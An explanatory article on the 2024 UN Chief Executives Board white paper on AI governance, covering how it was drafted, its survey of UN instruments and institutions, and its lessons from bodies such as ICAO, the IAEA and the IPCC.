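# The United Nations System White Paper on AI Governance (2024)

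## What is the white paper, and how was it made?

The UN Chief Executives Board's *United Nations system white paper on artificial intelligence governance* (2024) is a 57-page survey of what UN organisations already have that could help govern artificial intelligence (AI): treaties, technical standards and guidelines, and institutions with decades of practice in regulating other technologies. A working group from more than 40 UN organisations wrote it between October 2023 and April 2024. The group concluded that existing international law and UN rules are a strong foundation, that no single institutional design suits every use of AI, and that the UN should continue its networked approach, in which many existing bodies share and coordinate the work. The paper is not binding, and governments did not negotiate it. The group addressed its recommendations to UN organisations and a panel of outside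 experts for consideration.

The white paper came out of an argument over who should govern generative AI as it spread from late 2022 onwards. Some experts proposed new international bodies, while others wanted existing institutions to do the job. The working group mentioned both positions but spent most of the paper on what existing institutions could offer. This focus is roughly what one would expect, since the group's members came from those institutions and were instructed to find out what those institutions already had.

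### The bodies involved

The UN system includes the United Nations itself, with its funds and programmes such as the children's fund UNICEF, and specialised agencies that are legally separate from it, such as the World Health Organization (WHO). Each specialised agency has its own founding treaty, member states and governing assembly, and the UN Secretary-General cannot give orders to its head. Some organisations in the system have a mandate for a sector such as health or aviation, others for a principle such as human rights, and others for a group of people such as children or refugees.

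AI falls under nearly all of these mandates. For example, AI systems depend on data, and the UN Chief Executives Board's *United Nations System White Paper on AI Governance* (2024), an unedited text of 2 May, lists eleven organisations with their own instruments or projects on data, including WHO and the Universal Postal Union. (An instrument is any treaty, resolution, standard, guideline or tool that sets or supports rules, whether or not it is legally binding.) Unless these organisations consult each other, they can easily give a government different advice.

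UN organisations coordinate through the UN System Chief Executives Board for Coordination (CEB, or the Board). The Secretary-General chairs it, and its 31 members are the heads of UN organisations. According to its *Annual overview report of the United Nations System Chief Executives Board* (2024), the Board promotes coherence in policy and management, works within the mandates that governments have set, and reports to the Economic and Social Council, one of the UN's main intergovernmental organs. The Board can adopt a common position, but it cannot make rules for states or change an agency's mandate.

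Two committees prepare its work. The High-level Committee on Programmes (HLCP, or the Programmes Committee) handles policy, including how the world governs AI. The High-level Committee on Management (HLCM, or the Management Committee) handles administration, including how UN organisations use AI in their own offices. The white paper belongs to the Programmes Committee.

The UN Chief Executives Board had been discussing AI since November 2017, according to *Artificial intelligence*, its overview of that work. In October 2020 the Programmes Committee set up a temporary Inter-Agency Working Group on Artificial Intelligence (IAWG-AI), led by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which sets technical standards for telecommunications, and UNESCO, the agency for education, science and culture. Before the white paper, the group wrote ten ethical principles for the UN's own use of AI, which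 the Board endorsed in September 2022, according to the Board's *HLCP Inter-Agency Working Group on Artificial Intelligence (2020-2025)*. Separately, UNESCO's member states had adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, and ITU had published more than 100 AI standards.

The panel of outside experts is the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence (HLAB-AI, or the Advisory Body). The Secretary-General launched it on 26 October 2023, with Carme Artigas and James Manyika as co-chairs. According to the UN Chief Executives Board's *Summary of deliberations* (2023), its task was to make recommendations on the opportunities of AI, a shared scientific understanding of the risks, and international governance, including options for institutions. Its final report was due before the Summit of the Future in September 2024, where governments were to adopt a Global Digital Compact. The white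 paper was the UN system's contribution to the Advisory Body's work.

### From Copenhagen to the official document

The two committees requested the paper at a joint session in Copenhagen on 4 October 2023. The UN Chief Executives Board's *Report of the HLCP-HLCM Joint Session* (2023), document CEB/2023/7, lists the chairs as Inger Andersen, head of the UN Environment Programme, for the Programmes Committee, and Catherine Pollard, the UN's under-secretary-general for management, for the Management Committee. The committees asked the working group to analyse the institutional models and international rules within the UN system that could apply to AI, with a first draft due by the end of the year and a full one by the Programmes Committee's next session. They also decided on a companion framework for the use of AI inside UN organisations, which was assigned to a task force under the Management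 Committee.

The UN Chief Executives Board met in Manhasset, New York, on 9 and 10 November, devoted one of its three themed segments to AI, and saw early results from the working group's survey. According to the Board's account, members found fault with each of the usual ways to regulate. They thought industry self-regulation would not be enough because voluntary commitments are hard to enforce. They also noted that treaties take long political negotiations and are difficult to amend when the technology changes, and that companies may not comply with non-binding instruments. Members held that any model for governing AI had to fit the particular realities of the technology, and that the strengths and weaknesses of existing institutional frameworks should therefore be examined. The committees had already commissioned similar work.

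The Programmes Committee considered the full draft in New York on 11 and 12 March 2024. The UN Chief Executives Board's *Report of the High-level Committee on Programmes at its forty-seventh session* (2024) records strong support and no objection to the analysis. Members added to the risks in the draft, naming effects on peace, financial stability, decent work, international shipping and gender equality. Andersen stressed that the committee's process was distinct from that of the Advisory Body. The committee then approved the paper for transmission to the Board, subject to final inputs from members.

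Those inputs took another five weeks. The committee approved the paper on 16 April after a system-wide consultation, according to the cover of the next version, the UN Chief Executives Board's *United Nations System White Paper on AI Governance* (2024). The approval can reasonably be dated to either March, when it was conditional, or April, when it became final.

The Board held its next session in Santiago on 2 and 3 May, and the second unedited text is dated 2 May. The official document's cover also names the Santiago session, but according to the UN Chief Executives Board's *Summary of deliberations* (2024), the Board endorsed the white paper electronically, outside the session, together with a water strategy and two committee reports. The session's three themes were the state of the world, organised crime, and the Summit of the Future. AI came up under the last of these, in a discussion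 of the Global Digital Compact.

The official version, CEB/2024/1/Add.1, followed on 9 August 2024 as an addendum to the Santiago summary, and the UN reissued it on 24 October "for technical reasons". It reports 45 survey replies, up from 44 in the unedited texts, and omits their comparison between the energy needed to generate an image and to charge a smartphone. The August summary also says that effective AI governance "should" come through an ecosystem of functions such as research, standard-setting and monitoring, where the April summary said "could".

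The official text is also inconsistent about what the Board did. A note to the summary has the Board "welcoming" the outcome, while the main text has it "endorsing" the outcome. Both unedited drafts have "welcomed" in both places, and the first is dated the day of the committee's final approval, when the Board could hardly have acted on the finished paper. The word almost certainly goes back to November 2023, when the Board welcomed the outcomes of the Copenhagen session, including the decision to commission a paper. Someone seems to have updated one passage after the endorsement and missed the other.

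### What is in it

The paper has an introduction, three focus areas, a chapter of recommendations and four annexes. The focus areas are the existing UN instruments that bear on AI, the institutional functions that AI governance requires (such as assessing the science, setting norms or checking compliance), and lessons from existing UN structures and processes, including their methods for reacting quickly and anticipating change.

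Much of the introduction concerns inequality. The working group described AI as a value chain that runs from computer hardware and cloud platforms through data and models to applications and services. It observed that most of the companies that profit from AI are in a few countries, while workers in developing countries label data and moderate content for limited gain. Other countries supply little besides the minerals for chips.

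The first annex, on risks, discusses the UN's own position more openly than the summary does. The group noted concern that the hundreds of AI principles issued in recent years have not come with effective accountability and redress. It also pointed out that private companies drive most AI development, while the UN deals mainly with states. Enforcing any UN instrument therefore depends on governments' legal capacity, resources and willingness, which is as much a difficulty for the networked approach as for any new body.

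### The survey and its limits

The working group began desk research in early October 2023. It read recent literature on how the world might govern AI, including a proposal by Robert Trager and colleagues for an international system that certifies whole jurisdictions, and a review by Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos of proposals for international AI institutions. At the same time, it surveyed 57 UN entities, of which 45 (79 per cent) replied. Respondents included the International Monetary Fund, the International Atomic Energy Agency and the UN's tourism body.

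Ten entities then gave follow-up interviews by video, each lasting 45 to 60 minutes. They received the main questions in advance, but the discussion could go beyond them. The group chose the ten for the relevance and depth of their survey answers. It looked for entities that had instruments on AI or related subjects, had experience with complex global problems (such as bringing private companies into governance), or had work planned or under way on the risks that ranked highest in the survey.

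According to the third annex, over 80 per cent of UN entities, 37 in all, were using AI or exploring it. Of these, 28 (76 per cent) had internal guidelines or policies on AI. The working group put this result under the heading that AI is "already widely used" in the UN system, which overstates it, because the figure combines use with exploration. The percentage also covers only the entities that replied to the survey. The share among all 57 entities surveyed could be anywhere from 65 to 86 per cent, depending on the twelve that did not reply.

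The survey also covered which risks the UN system should prioritize. A majority of respondents placed data bias, discrimination and a deepening digital divide among the top three. AI-generated misinformation and disinformation came next, along with rapid deployment without adequate guard rails and cybersecurity risks. Asked what the UN should do to support international governance, virtually every entity chose building the capacity of public administrations, ahead of AI literacy and digital public infrastructure. The annex gives no percentages for either ranking, so it is unclear how close the other choices came.

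The question was about priorities for the UN system, and an agency may well leave out a danger that it considers grave but can do little about. This could be why existential risk is not among the leading answers, even though the summary's first sentence mentions it as a concern of numerous global leaders. A great many of these organisations already help governments build capacity, so their near-unanimity on this is good evidence of where the UN system expects to be useful, but weaker evidence of what AI governance most needs.

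The method is a sensible way to compile an inventory. An agency's staff know which treaties and guidelines they administer, and asking 57 entities the same questions is a reasonable way to find overlaps. The method is less suited to judging whether the instruments work, because the agencies described their own activities, the interviews went to those with the most to report, and the committee that approved the result represents the same organisations. The survey did not go to governments, companies or civil society groups. The UN Chief Executives Board's summary credits the UN system with a "proactive role" on AI, but that judgement rests largely on what the system reported about itself.

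The working group conceded part of this, saying that it had not assessed the quality of the instruments, compared them with other international or regional ones, or classified them legally. A guideline's place on the list therefore means that a UN organisation considers it relevant, but not that any government follows it or that it does better than a regional law such as the European Union's AI Act.

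The inventory is also incomplete, and the group called it "indicative and non-exhaustive". UN-Habitat, the UN's agency for cities, has four entries in the list of instruments but is not among the 45 respondents, so some of the material must have come in another way. The International Maritime Organization is not among the respondents either, although the group drew lessons from how the world governs shipping.

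## Which existing UN laws, standards and guidelines does it say apply to AI?

The working group listed human rights treaties, labour conventions, copyright treaties, technical standards, UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and dozens of guidelines and reports. The treaties on the list already cover most of the ways an AI system can wrong a person, which supports the group's claim that the UN has a strong foundation to build on. But states didn't write any of the binding rules specifically for AI, and the instruments that UN organisations did write for AI are all voluntary.

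### Counting the instruments

The group sorted the instruments into four kinds. Some are about AI itself, and others concern related matters such as data protection. General international law, such as the human rights treaties, applies to AI even though it was not written with AI in mind. Instruments on other global problems, such as the ozone layer, do not apply to AI but may offer lessons.

The full list is in the fourth annex, which has columns for all of these except the last. A count of the table in the UN Chief Executives Board's official text gives roughly the following:

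| Column in the annex | Rows | Marked as binding | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| On AI | 19 | 0 | UNESCO's recommendation, ITU's standards, WHO's guidance on AI for health |
| Interrelated with AI | 22 | 5 | Copyright treaties, UNICEF's data protection policy |
| Applicable to AI | 31 | 20 | Human rights covenants, labour conventions, the biological weapons convention |
| Total | 72 | 25 | |

The white paper refers to "over 50" laws and instruments, which is accurate but imprecise, since the table in the official version lists 72. The unedited May text from the UN System Chief Executives Board for Coordination (2024) uses the same phrase, but its table had 73 rows, with the disability convention and a labour convention on discrimination each listed twice. The official version removed both repeats and added the UN's principles for information integrity.

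Neither number is a good measure of how much regulation exists. All of ITU's AI standards share one row. The UN Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) has eleven rows, more than any other body, and they include a guide to lean manufacturing and a regional trade report. At least three entries were unfinished, including UN-Habitat's guidelines for smart cities. The official version's heading for the annex, "Instruments, documents or tools", is more accurate than the May text's "Instruments".

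At least two of the 25 binding marks are also doubtful. The annex defines binding as legally binding for member states that have ratified the instrument. The Sendai Framework for Disaster Risk Reduction is a voluntary 2015 agreement that no state has ratified, so its mark is almost certainly a mistake. The World Bank's Environmental and Social Framework is also marked binding, with a footnote limiting this to one type of World Bank financing. But borrowers take on those duties through their loan agreements, and there is no treaty to ratify.

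Ratification is important for AI because so few countries lead its development. China has signed the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights but not ratified it, and the United States has not ratified the Convention on the Rights of the Child. The annex can therefore list a rule as binding even if it does not bind the country where a model is built.

No row in the table is marked as both binding and about AI. A government that wants a legal duty must therefore work out what a general treaty requires of AI, because the detailed guidance on AI is not binding. Most of the practical work is connecting the treaties to that guidance through national laws, purchasing rules and the interpretations of expert committees.

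### Instruments on AI itself

UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence is the broadest of these. UNESCO's 193 member states produced it, and it covers AI systems from research and design through use to disassembly. It combines general principles, such as transparency and accountability, with chapters on policy areas including education, gender and the environment. The OECD's database entry *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes implementation as voluntary.

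The recommendation affects AI systems mainly through two tools, which UNESCO launched in Prague in December 2022. One is the readiness assessment methodology, which a government uses to examine itself. The government sets up a steering committee of ministers, companies, academics and civil society, and the assessment looks for gaps in the country's laws, society, economy, science and education, and technical infrastructure. UNESCO publishes the results. Chile's assessment led to advice to update its data protection and cybersecurity laws. If Chile's legislators act on such advice, the rules that bind companies running AI systems there will come from Chilean law rather than from the recommendation.

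The other tool, the Ethical Impact Assessment, is more direct because a ministry can use it to assess an AI system as part of buying it. Although the instrument is voluntary, a supplier that wants the contract has a commercial reason to cooperate.

The working group wrote in one passage that UNESCO was piloting the readiness assessment method in a first group of 50 countries, and in another that UNESCO's observatory already offered reports from over 50. More reports have followed. According to Digital Watch's *AI Readiness Assessment Report highlights India's progress and gaps in ethical AI*, UNESCO and India's technology ministry launched India's report at the India AI Impact Summit in 2026, after consulting more than 600 people from government, universities, industry and civil society. These figures show demand for the tool but don't measure how many governments changed a law afterwards,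 which would be a better test.

UNESCO itself still treats implementation of the recommendation as unfinished. In September 2026, almost five years after the recommendation was adopted, UNESCO held its fourth global forum on AI ethics in Riyadh. Deputy director-general Åsa Regnér said there that governance "struggles to keep pace" with AI and that the forum would explore how to put ethical principles into practice, according to *UNESCO's AI ethics forum opens in Riyadh, calls for practical governance* (Xinhua, 2026).

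ITU's standards are far more technical. In 2024 ITU had published over 100 standards on AI, with 120 more in development. ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2025) counts over 470 published or in development, about double the earlier total. ITU's multimedia study group alone had published more than 150 by November 2025. Many of ITU's AI standards concern matters such as managing telecom networks or processing video, so the total is a poor measure of how well they cover the risks that worry governments.

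Some of the newer standards come closer to those worries. In December 2025 ITU approved Recommendation F.748.77, a general framework for assessing foundation models, which are large models that developers train on broad data and adapt to many uses. It sets out criteria and procedures for evaluating performance, reliability and security, according to CADE's *ITU publishes new standard for assessing AI foundation models*. A month later ITU approved Q.4081, on monitoring the AI systems that help to run telecom networks. CADE's *ITU adopts standard for monitoring AI systems in telecom networks* notes that these systems rely on models trained on past data, and that operators are to monitor long-term accuracy, among other things.

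ITU calls its standards recommendations, and developers have to follow these two only if a national law or a contract requires it. The working group accepted this, describing standards as one tool among several and naming national mandates, government purchasing and market incentives as ways to spread them. It also warned that market forces may not be enough to produce standards for fundamental research, which is a long way from producing anything to sell. Governments still made AI standards for security and interoperability a priority at ITU's top conference, which ended in Doha on 27 November 2026, according to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*.

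The group's best evidence that voluntary guidance can have effects comes from smaller instruments. Scotland built UNICEF's guidance on AI for children into its national AI strategy. INTERPOL and 15 law enforcement agencies tested a toolkit on responsible AI from UNICRI, the UN's crime and justice research institute. UNICRI also wrote a framework on police use of facial recognition with INTERPOL, the World Economic Forum and the Dutch police, and some states were considering whether to adopt it into law. The governments and agencies in these examples were willing to use the guidance, and the group gave no example of guidance restraining one that was not.

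### Data and copyright

Rules about data affect AI systems even if they never mention AI. For example, UNICEF's policy on personal data sets out how such data may be used and must be protected. The policy would apply if a UNICEF office wanted to train a model on children's records, just as it would to any other processing. It is an internal policy, so it does not govern what companies do with children's data.

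The Berne Convention, a copyright treaty, requires its member states to give authors an exclusive right to authorise copies of their work, with limited exceptions. Training a large language model usually involves copying huge amounts of text. Whether an exception covers this copying depends largely on national law, which differs between countries. The working group noted the concern about training on copyrighted material without taking a side. It also said patent law is unclear on whether inventors can patent something they "co-developed" with AI, and on how they can meet disclosure requirements when nobody can fully explain the algorithm.

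The White Paper does not always sort these instruments consistently. Its text places the copyright treaties under general international law, but its annex lists them as interrelated with AI. This matters little, since the group meant its categories only as an aid to analysis.

### General law, and the human rights argument

The group's main legal argument is that human rights are technology-neutral. Human rights treaties protect people against certain kinds of treatment, whatever tool is involved, so a state's duty not to discriminate covers its use of software as well as paper files. Governments therefore do not need a new treaty for each new technology, although they may need guidance on how to apply the existing ones. The UN General Assembly and the Human Rights Council have both affirmed that human rights apply throughout the life cycle of AI systems.

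Article 17 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, for example, prohibits arbitrary or unlawful interference with a person's privacy. Suppose the police scan the face of everyone at a demonstration and compare the images with a database. If the state has ratified the covenant, it needs a law that permits the scan and a good enough reason for it, whether an officer or an algorithm compares the faces. The covenant does not bind a shop that uses the same system on its customers, but the state has a duty to protect people from the interference, usually by passing and enforcing a privacy law.

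Expert committees can extend a treaty to new technology by interpreting it. An optional protocol to the Convention on the Rights of the Child requires states to criminalise child sexual abuse material. In 2019 the committee that monitors the convention issued guidelines that never mention AI but encourage states to cover "representations of non-existing children". The working group observed that this makes the guidelines directly relevant to synthetic images such as deepfakes. A country that follows them can prosecute someone who generates such images even if no real child appears in them. The guidelines only encourage this, so countries that define the crime more narrowly may still have a loophole. ITU has since led the drafting of a joint statement on child protection and AI with the same committee and UNICEF.

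Existing labour standards also apply to AI. States that have ratified the International Labour Organization's Discrimination Convention of 1958 must pursue a national policy of equal opportunity in employment. Recruitment software that ranks women below equally qualified men produces the kind of discrimination that this policy is meant to eliminate. The organisation's declaration on fundamental rights at work applies to all member states, including those that have not ratified the relevant conventions. Neither text contains instructions for testing recruitment software for bias.

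The annex also includes two instruments on weapons. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires a state to check whether a new weapon would be illegal before using it, which clearly covers weapons guided by AI. The biological weapons convention is less directly connected to AI. The May text briefly explained that AI could reduce barriers to developing biological weapons, but the official version omits this. The convention bans these weapons however they are designed, but it has no rules on how developers should test or release AI models that could help design them.

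The argument from technological neutrality is sound but limited. It is strongest where an AI system harms an identifiable person in a way the law already recognises, such as discrimination or surveillance. It is less useful for deciding what developers should do before any harm occurs, because a right to privacy or equality does not determine which safety tests are adequate. AI systems are also opaque, so an applicant may have no way to find out why the software rejected her.

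The other major limit is that treaties bind states, while companies build most AI. The working group distinguished states' binding obligations from businesses' "responsibility" to respect human rights. Companies do not reliably meet that responsibility on their own. In March 2026 UNESCO and the Thomson Reuters Foundation reported significant gaps in how companies around the world govern AI and warned that adoption was outpacing accountability, according to Media Rights Agenda's *UNESCO, Thomson Reuters Foundation Publish New Report Highlighting Gaps in AI Governance*.

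Some civil society groups wanted to apply human rights standards to the UN's own plans as well. Global Partners Digital and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law called on the UN to assess the human rights impact of any new AI governance body before creating it, and to publish the findings (GPD and ECNL, 2024).

### Lessons from ozone and tobacco

The working group discussed the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer and WHO's tobacco convention as examples of successful agreements, though neither governs AI or is in the annex. It attributed their success partly to scientific and political consensus and partly to how specific they were. Negotiators could agree more easily on replacing certain chemicals in refrigerators, or on banning the sale of tobacco to minors, than on protecting the atmosphere or public health in general.

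For AI, the group suggested separating uses for the public good, such as climate modelling and public health, from commercial and military ones. States could then agree on narrow topics and achieve "small but material wins" sooner. The group is probably right that agreement is easiest on public-good uses. But the Montreal Protocol mattered because it restricted profitable products that were doing the damage. The equivalent for AI would be an agreement on some of the commercial or military uses that the group proposed to set apart.

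### No international route to redress

The working group found no internationally coordinated mechanism specifically to provide redress for harms from AI, although there were voluntary efforts to record AI incidents. This is perhaps the most important gap in the inventory, because the group considered redress essential where AI causes discriminatory harm.

The group offered several existing procedures as models:

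- **Human rights bodies:** Individuals and groups can complain to the Human Rights Council and, where a state has accepted the procedure, to the committees that monitor the treaties. Independent experts appointed by the Council can also write to governments about individual cases.
- **Labour:** The International Labour Organization regularly reviews how states apply the conventions they have ratified. It also has complaint procedures, including a special one on freedom of association.
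- **Drugs:** Governments report to the International Narcotics Control Board and can update their estimates between regular reports.
- **Radio:** The Radio Regulations Board, whose members ITU's member states elect, considers unresolved cases of interference between radio services.
- **Culture:** States report every four years on how they carry out a UNESCO convention on cultural diversity.

Only the human rights and labour procedures are much use as models of redress. The others are ways for governments to report or to settle technical disputes, and a person harmed by an AI system could not use them. Even the human rights committees hear complaints only against states, normally after the person has tried the national courts, and they cannot force a government to comply. If a foreign company's software wrongly caused someone to lose a job, she would have to complain that her own government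 had failed to protect her.

The group suggested giving the existing human rights bodies more capacity to deal with AI. It also considered an international or regional committee to receive complaints about AI after people had exhausted national remedies. It did not say whether the committee could hear complaints against companies, where the existing procedures are weakest.

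## What does it learn from existing international institutions?

The working group studied existing institutions instead of designing a new agency for AI. It looked at how they do four jobs that AI governance would need: assessing the science, setting norms, monitoring and enforcing rules, and helping countries develop the technology. It concluded from this that there is no "one-size-fits-all" model and that several bodies should share the work. The white paper is better on how each institution works than on which to copy, and it describes the limits of the nuclear and aviation models fairly candidly.

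### Assessing the science

The 195 member governments of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) select a bureau of 34 people. National focal points keep lists of experts, and thousands of scientists review the existing research and write assessment reports. A similar platform on biodiversity, which 94 governments founded in 2012, also draws on the knowledge of Indigenous communities.

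The group concluded that an independent panel of experts from many disciplines adds legitimacy and helps governments agree on what to do. It also noted a concern that a few companies control the information about AI research and safety, and that their announcements can feed market hype. A public panel would give governments another source of information. But an AI panel would need developers to give it access to their models, whereas climate scientists can measure the atmosphere without a company's permission. The group did not say how the panel would get that access.

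*A Global Architecture for Artificial Intelligence* (Fournier-Tombs, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2023), a UN University note that the working group cited, argued that the IPCC's cycles of six or seven years are too long for AI and suggested reports at least once a year. *AI Global Governance* (Canales, McDonald and Barber, 2024), a civil society study, added that most IPCC experts come from the global North, partly because scientists elsewhere lack funding to take part.

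The group called scientific consensus "often a precursor" of global cooperation, but by its own account, governments created the IPCC after years of growing political concern, including a UN conference in 1972, the Brundtland report on sustainable development in 1987 and the Montreal Protocol. Simon Chesterman, a legal scholar who was principal researcher for the Advisory Body, is less optimistic about consensus. His *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) describes climate change as a slow-moving crisis on which action is still difficult despite fairly clear scientific agreement. A panel on AI would probably be worth having, but governments could accept its findings and still disagree about the rules.

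### Setting norms

The institutions in this group differ mainly in who takes part. At ITU, companies, governments and academics bring proposals to technical study groups, which work by consensus. Industry often leads. If a standard relies on a company's patents, ITU's patent policy calls on the company to license them on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, so that competitors can also use the standard.

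UNESCO starts with expert advice. Its commission on the ethics of science and technology published a preliminary study on AI in 2018, and the member states then asked for what became the 2021 recommendation. They later used the same process to request an instrument on neurotechnology.

The International Labour Organization's three-party system puts trade unions and employers' organisations on an equal footing with governments, but it is slow. Before members adopt a labour standard, the secretariat does years of research, experts meet, and governments, unions and employers go through two rounds of consultation.

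The group's fourth example was the Montreal Protocol, the first treaty that every country in the world ratified. The group credited this to unusually close cooperation between governments and between the public and private sectors, and noted that the treaty spurred investment in alternatives to the banned chemicals.

The group concluded from these cases that all stakeholders, including governments, should help write standards for technologies that could seriously harm people's fundamental rights. The labour model goes furthest because it gives workers' representatives a real share in the decision. It would be hard to copy for AI because the people affected by a policing or credit-scoring system usually have no organisation like a union that could send delegates. ITU is open to civil society, but the group acknowledged that UN bodies have had trouble including it. Companies can also more easily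 afford to send engineers to meetings.

### Monitoring and enforcement

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is the best example of an agency that gets states to follow rules without any power to punish them. Its system works like this:

1. Every member state has a vote in the Assembly, which elects a permanent Council of 36 states.
2. The Council adopts a standard if two-thirds of its members vote for it. Companies can comment but not vote, even though they will have to comply.
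3. Each member state must then comply, unless it registers its disapproval or notifies ICAO of how its own rules differ.
4. ICAO audits states, on site or remotely, to see how well they oversee aviation and how far they meet the standards.
5. ICAO cannot enforce the results. But many countries have made its standards minimum requirements in national law, and US authorities can keep out flights that do not meet them.

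ICAO provides information about a country's safety oversight, but the pressure to improve it comes from states with large markets. If an audit finds that a country's inspectors rarely check whether its airlines maintain their aircraft, ICAO can only report this and recommend improvements. But if the United States then bars those airlines, they lose a valuable market, and their government has a strong reason to hire more inspectors.

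The International Maritime Organization also audits states and makes recommendations that it cannot enforce. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has stronger powers. It signs legally binding safeguards agreements with states, independently verifies that they are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, and reports violations to the Security Council, which can impose penalties.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) makes a similar distinction between bodies that monitor how countries regulate and more intrusive inspections, for example of large data centres. It also raises the possibility that future rules will limit access to powerful AI in countries that govern it badly, the AI equivalent of barring an airline. This could work well on a country that needs foreign models or chips, but much less well on the United States or China, which have large markets and their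 own leading developers. Canales and colleagues warned about the influence of the United States even in aviation, where it provides about a fifth of ICAO's funding.

### Why these models transfer poorly to AI

The working group gave a political and a practical reason for caution. The political reason is that governments have different safety thresholds and regulatory approaches for AI, whereas after decades of coordination they broadly agree on what makes aircraft, ships and nuclear plants safe. An aeroplane must meet all the safety criteria before it flies, while developers release new AI models at record rates. The practical reason is that there may be no one place to inspect AI systems, because they are more diffuse and decentralised, and some are open-source. Inspectors can examine a ship or a stock of fissile material before anyone uses it.

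The political reason is weaker than it looks, because some of today's agreement on aviation is a result of having ICAO. According to the white paper, most countries had their own aviation rules, or limited ones, when governments set ICAO up. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, makes a similar point about the IAEA, whose first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors. He also argues that the key states already agree to a remarkable degree that the most advanced AI could threaten national security, and that testing models would provide evidence where scientists disagree.

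The practical reason is harder to answer. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) calls nuclear safeguards the most frequently cited model for international AI governance, but argues that AI capabilities have no equivalent of the nuclear material that inspectors can measure. An "IAEA for AI" might therefore copy the agency's structure without the knowledge that makes its inspections meaningful.

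In reply, Belfield proposes inspecting a model's training instead of the finished software. Training the largest models takes huge data centres, a lot of electricity and specialised chips. Many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas each good that nuclear suppliers control has 6 to 59 manufacturers. An agency could therefore track chips and audit data centres.

This is a good reply for the largest training runs. It would not help much with a model that a developer has already published for download, because people can copy and run it with far less computing power than its training took. An inspector who counts chips also learns only roughly what a model can do. Belfield accepts that the case for his proposals would be much weaker if algorithms improved significantly or developers could spread training over many sites.

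*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) concludes, much as the working group did, that AI governance "cannot simply replicate existing institutional models". The group still thought that AI auditors could learn from the existing agencies about staffing, skills, checklists and what to do after a failed audit. They could also learn how long it takes to introduce, test and adopt an international standard, which can be several years.

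### Certification and existential risk

Despite these doubts, the group saw a case for globally coordinated minimum safety standards and certification for AI systems, especially high-risk ones. It expected certification to differ by sector, and UN agencies to work together on general-purpose systems used across many sectors. This is one of the white paper's boldest ideas, but the group left out most of the details, including what counts as high-risk and who would issue the certificates.

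ICAO audits governments and leaves them to certify aircraft, so the aviation model does not settle the second question. Trager and colleagues' proposal to certify whole jurisdictions follows that model closely. GovAI's *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* calls the certifying body the International AI Organization.

The World Health Organization's vaccine programme is closer to what the working group described. WHO evaluates vaccines against international standards, inspects sites where necessary, and relies on national regulators and laboratories for oversight and testing. A similar programme could work for AI that reads medical scans, because the task is specific and testers can compare its results with doctors' results. Such a programme would be far harder for a general-purpose model with thousands of uses, many of which its developer did not foresee.

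The group said very little about existential risk. In a single sentence at the end of its discussion of monitoring, it left the UN's role in addressing this risk, and complex AI-driven attacks on state assets, to "further deliberations", without saying who should deliberate or by when. Agencies for health, labour or aviation understandably had no ready answer, but this is the risk that a network of sectoral bodies seems least suited to handle, since a model that escaped human control would not be a problem for any one sector. The group's case for a network therefore rests mainly on other kinds of risk.

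### Development

The white paper takes examples from CERN, the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, and the UN Development Programme (UNDP). CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, lets 23 member states share a research programme that hardly any of them could afford alone. It grew out of a 1950 UNESCO resolution and practises open science. The Global Fund is a partnership of governments, foundations and civil society. Local bodies in each country manage its programmes, and it links funding to results. UNDP's country offices adapt its programmes to national needs.

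The group's lesson from CERN was to pool resources, particularly for AI in areas such as health and climate. Cost is a stronger argument for pooling now than when the group wrote. It put the cost of training a large language model at a few million dollars, a figure from 2023. Belfield projected in September 2024 that, if trends continued, the largest training runs would soon cost billions of dollars, and later tens of billions. CERN spends just over 1 billion Swiss francs a year, so one such run could exceed its annual spending. A "CERN for AI" with the same budget would have to build smaller models for public purposes rather than compete with the leading companies, which is roughly what the group had in mind.

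The group also called for "dual action" on safety and development. It observed that the treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons protect peaceful uses of the science, which can persuade many more countries to join. A government with no AI industry has little reason to join a body that only restricts AI, but it may well join one that also offers training and computing power. Canales and colleagues, however, thought an AI body modelled on the IAEA would find it difficult to impose binding safeguards on some countries while promoting the technology in the rest. The IAEA has operated with this tension for decades, so a new body could probably do the same, but it would need some way to keep the staff who promote AI from overruling its inspectors.

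### Cybersecurity as a division of labour

Cybersecurity was the group's main example of how UN bodies can share work on a subject that cuts across their mandates. ITU helps countries set up incident response teams and run drills. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime deals with cybercrime, the human rights bodies with effects on rights, and the Office for Disarmament Affairs with states' use of digital technology in matters of peace and security.

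This division of labour is sensible in principle, but the white paper offers no evidence that it has made anyone more secure. Some of the work also overlaps. In the same 2018 session, the UN General Assembly set up two separate groups on how states should behave in cyberspace, one of selected experts and the other open to all member states. Sharing work across a network cannot stop governments from creating rival forums when they disagree.

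### Speed and the role of companies

The group looked for ways to make rules faster, and found several:

- ITU has a fast-track procedure that can approve a technical standard in as little as five weeks.
- The Maritime Labour Convention of 2006 has an opt-out for amendments. Ordinarily a change to a treaty binds only the states that ratify it, which can take years. Here an amendment takes effect for a state unless it objects.
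- The UN refugee agency can issue interim guidance while system-wide standards are still in preparation.

The opt-out is the most promising of these for a treaty on AI, because a change doesn't have to wait for busy or indifferent governments to approve it. But it only works once states have agreed on the original treaty. The full process at ITU takes longer than five weeks, since that figure covers approval and not the technical work before it.

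The group warned that agility in a project or small programme is different from agility in an institution, or in a process that involves all member states. A UN agency can test an AI tool in a "sandbox", a controlled environment for experiments, without needing agreement from all 193 member states. The group suggested regional or sectoral approaches where global ones are too slow.

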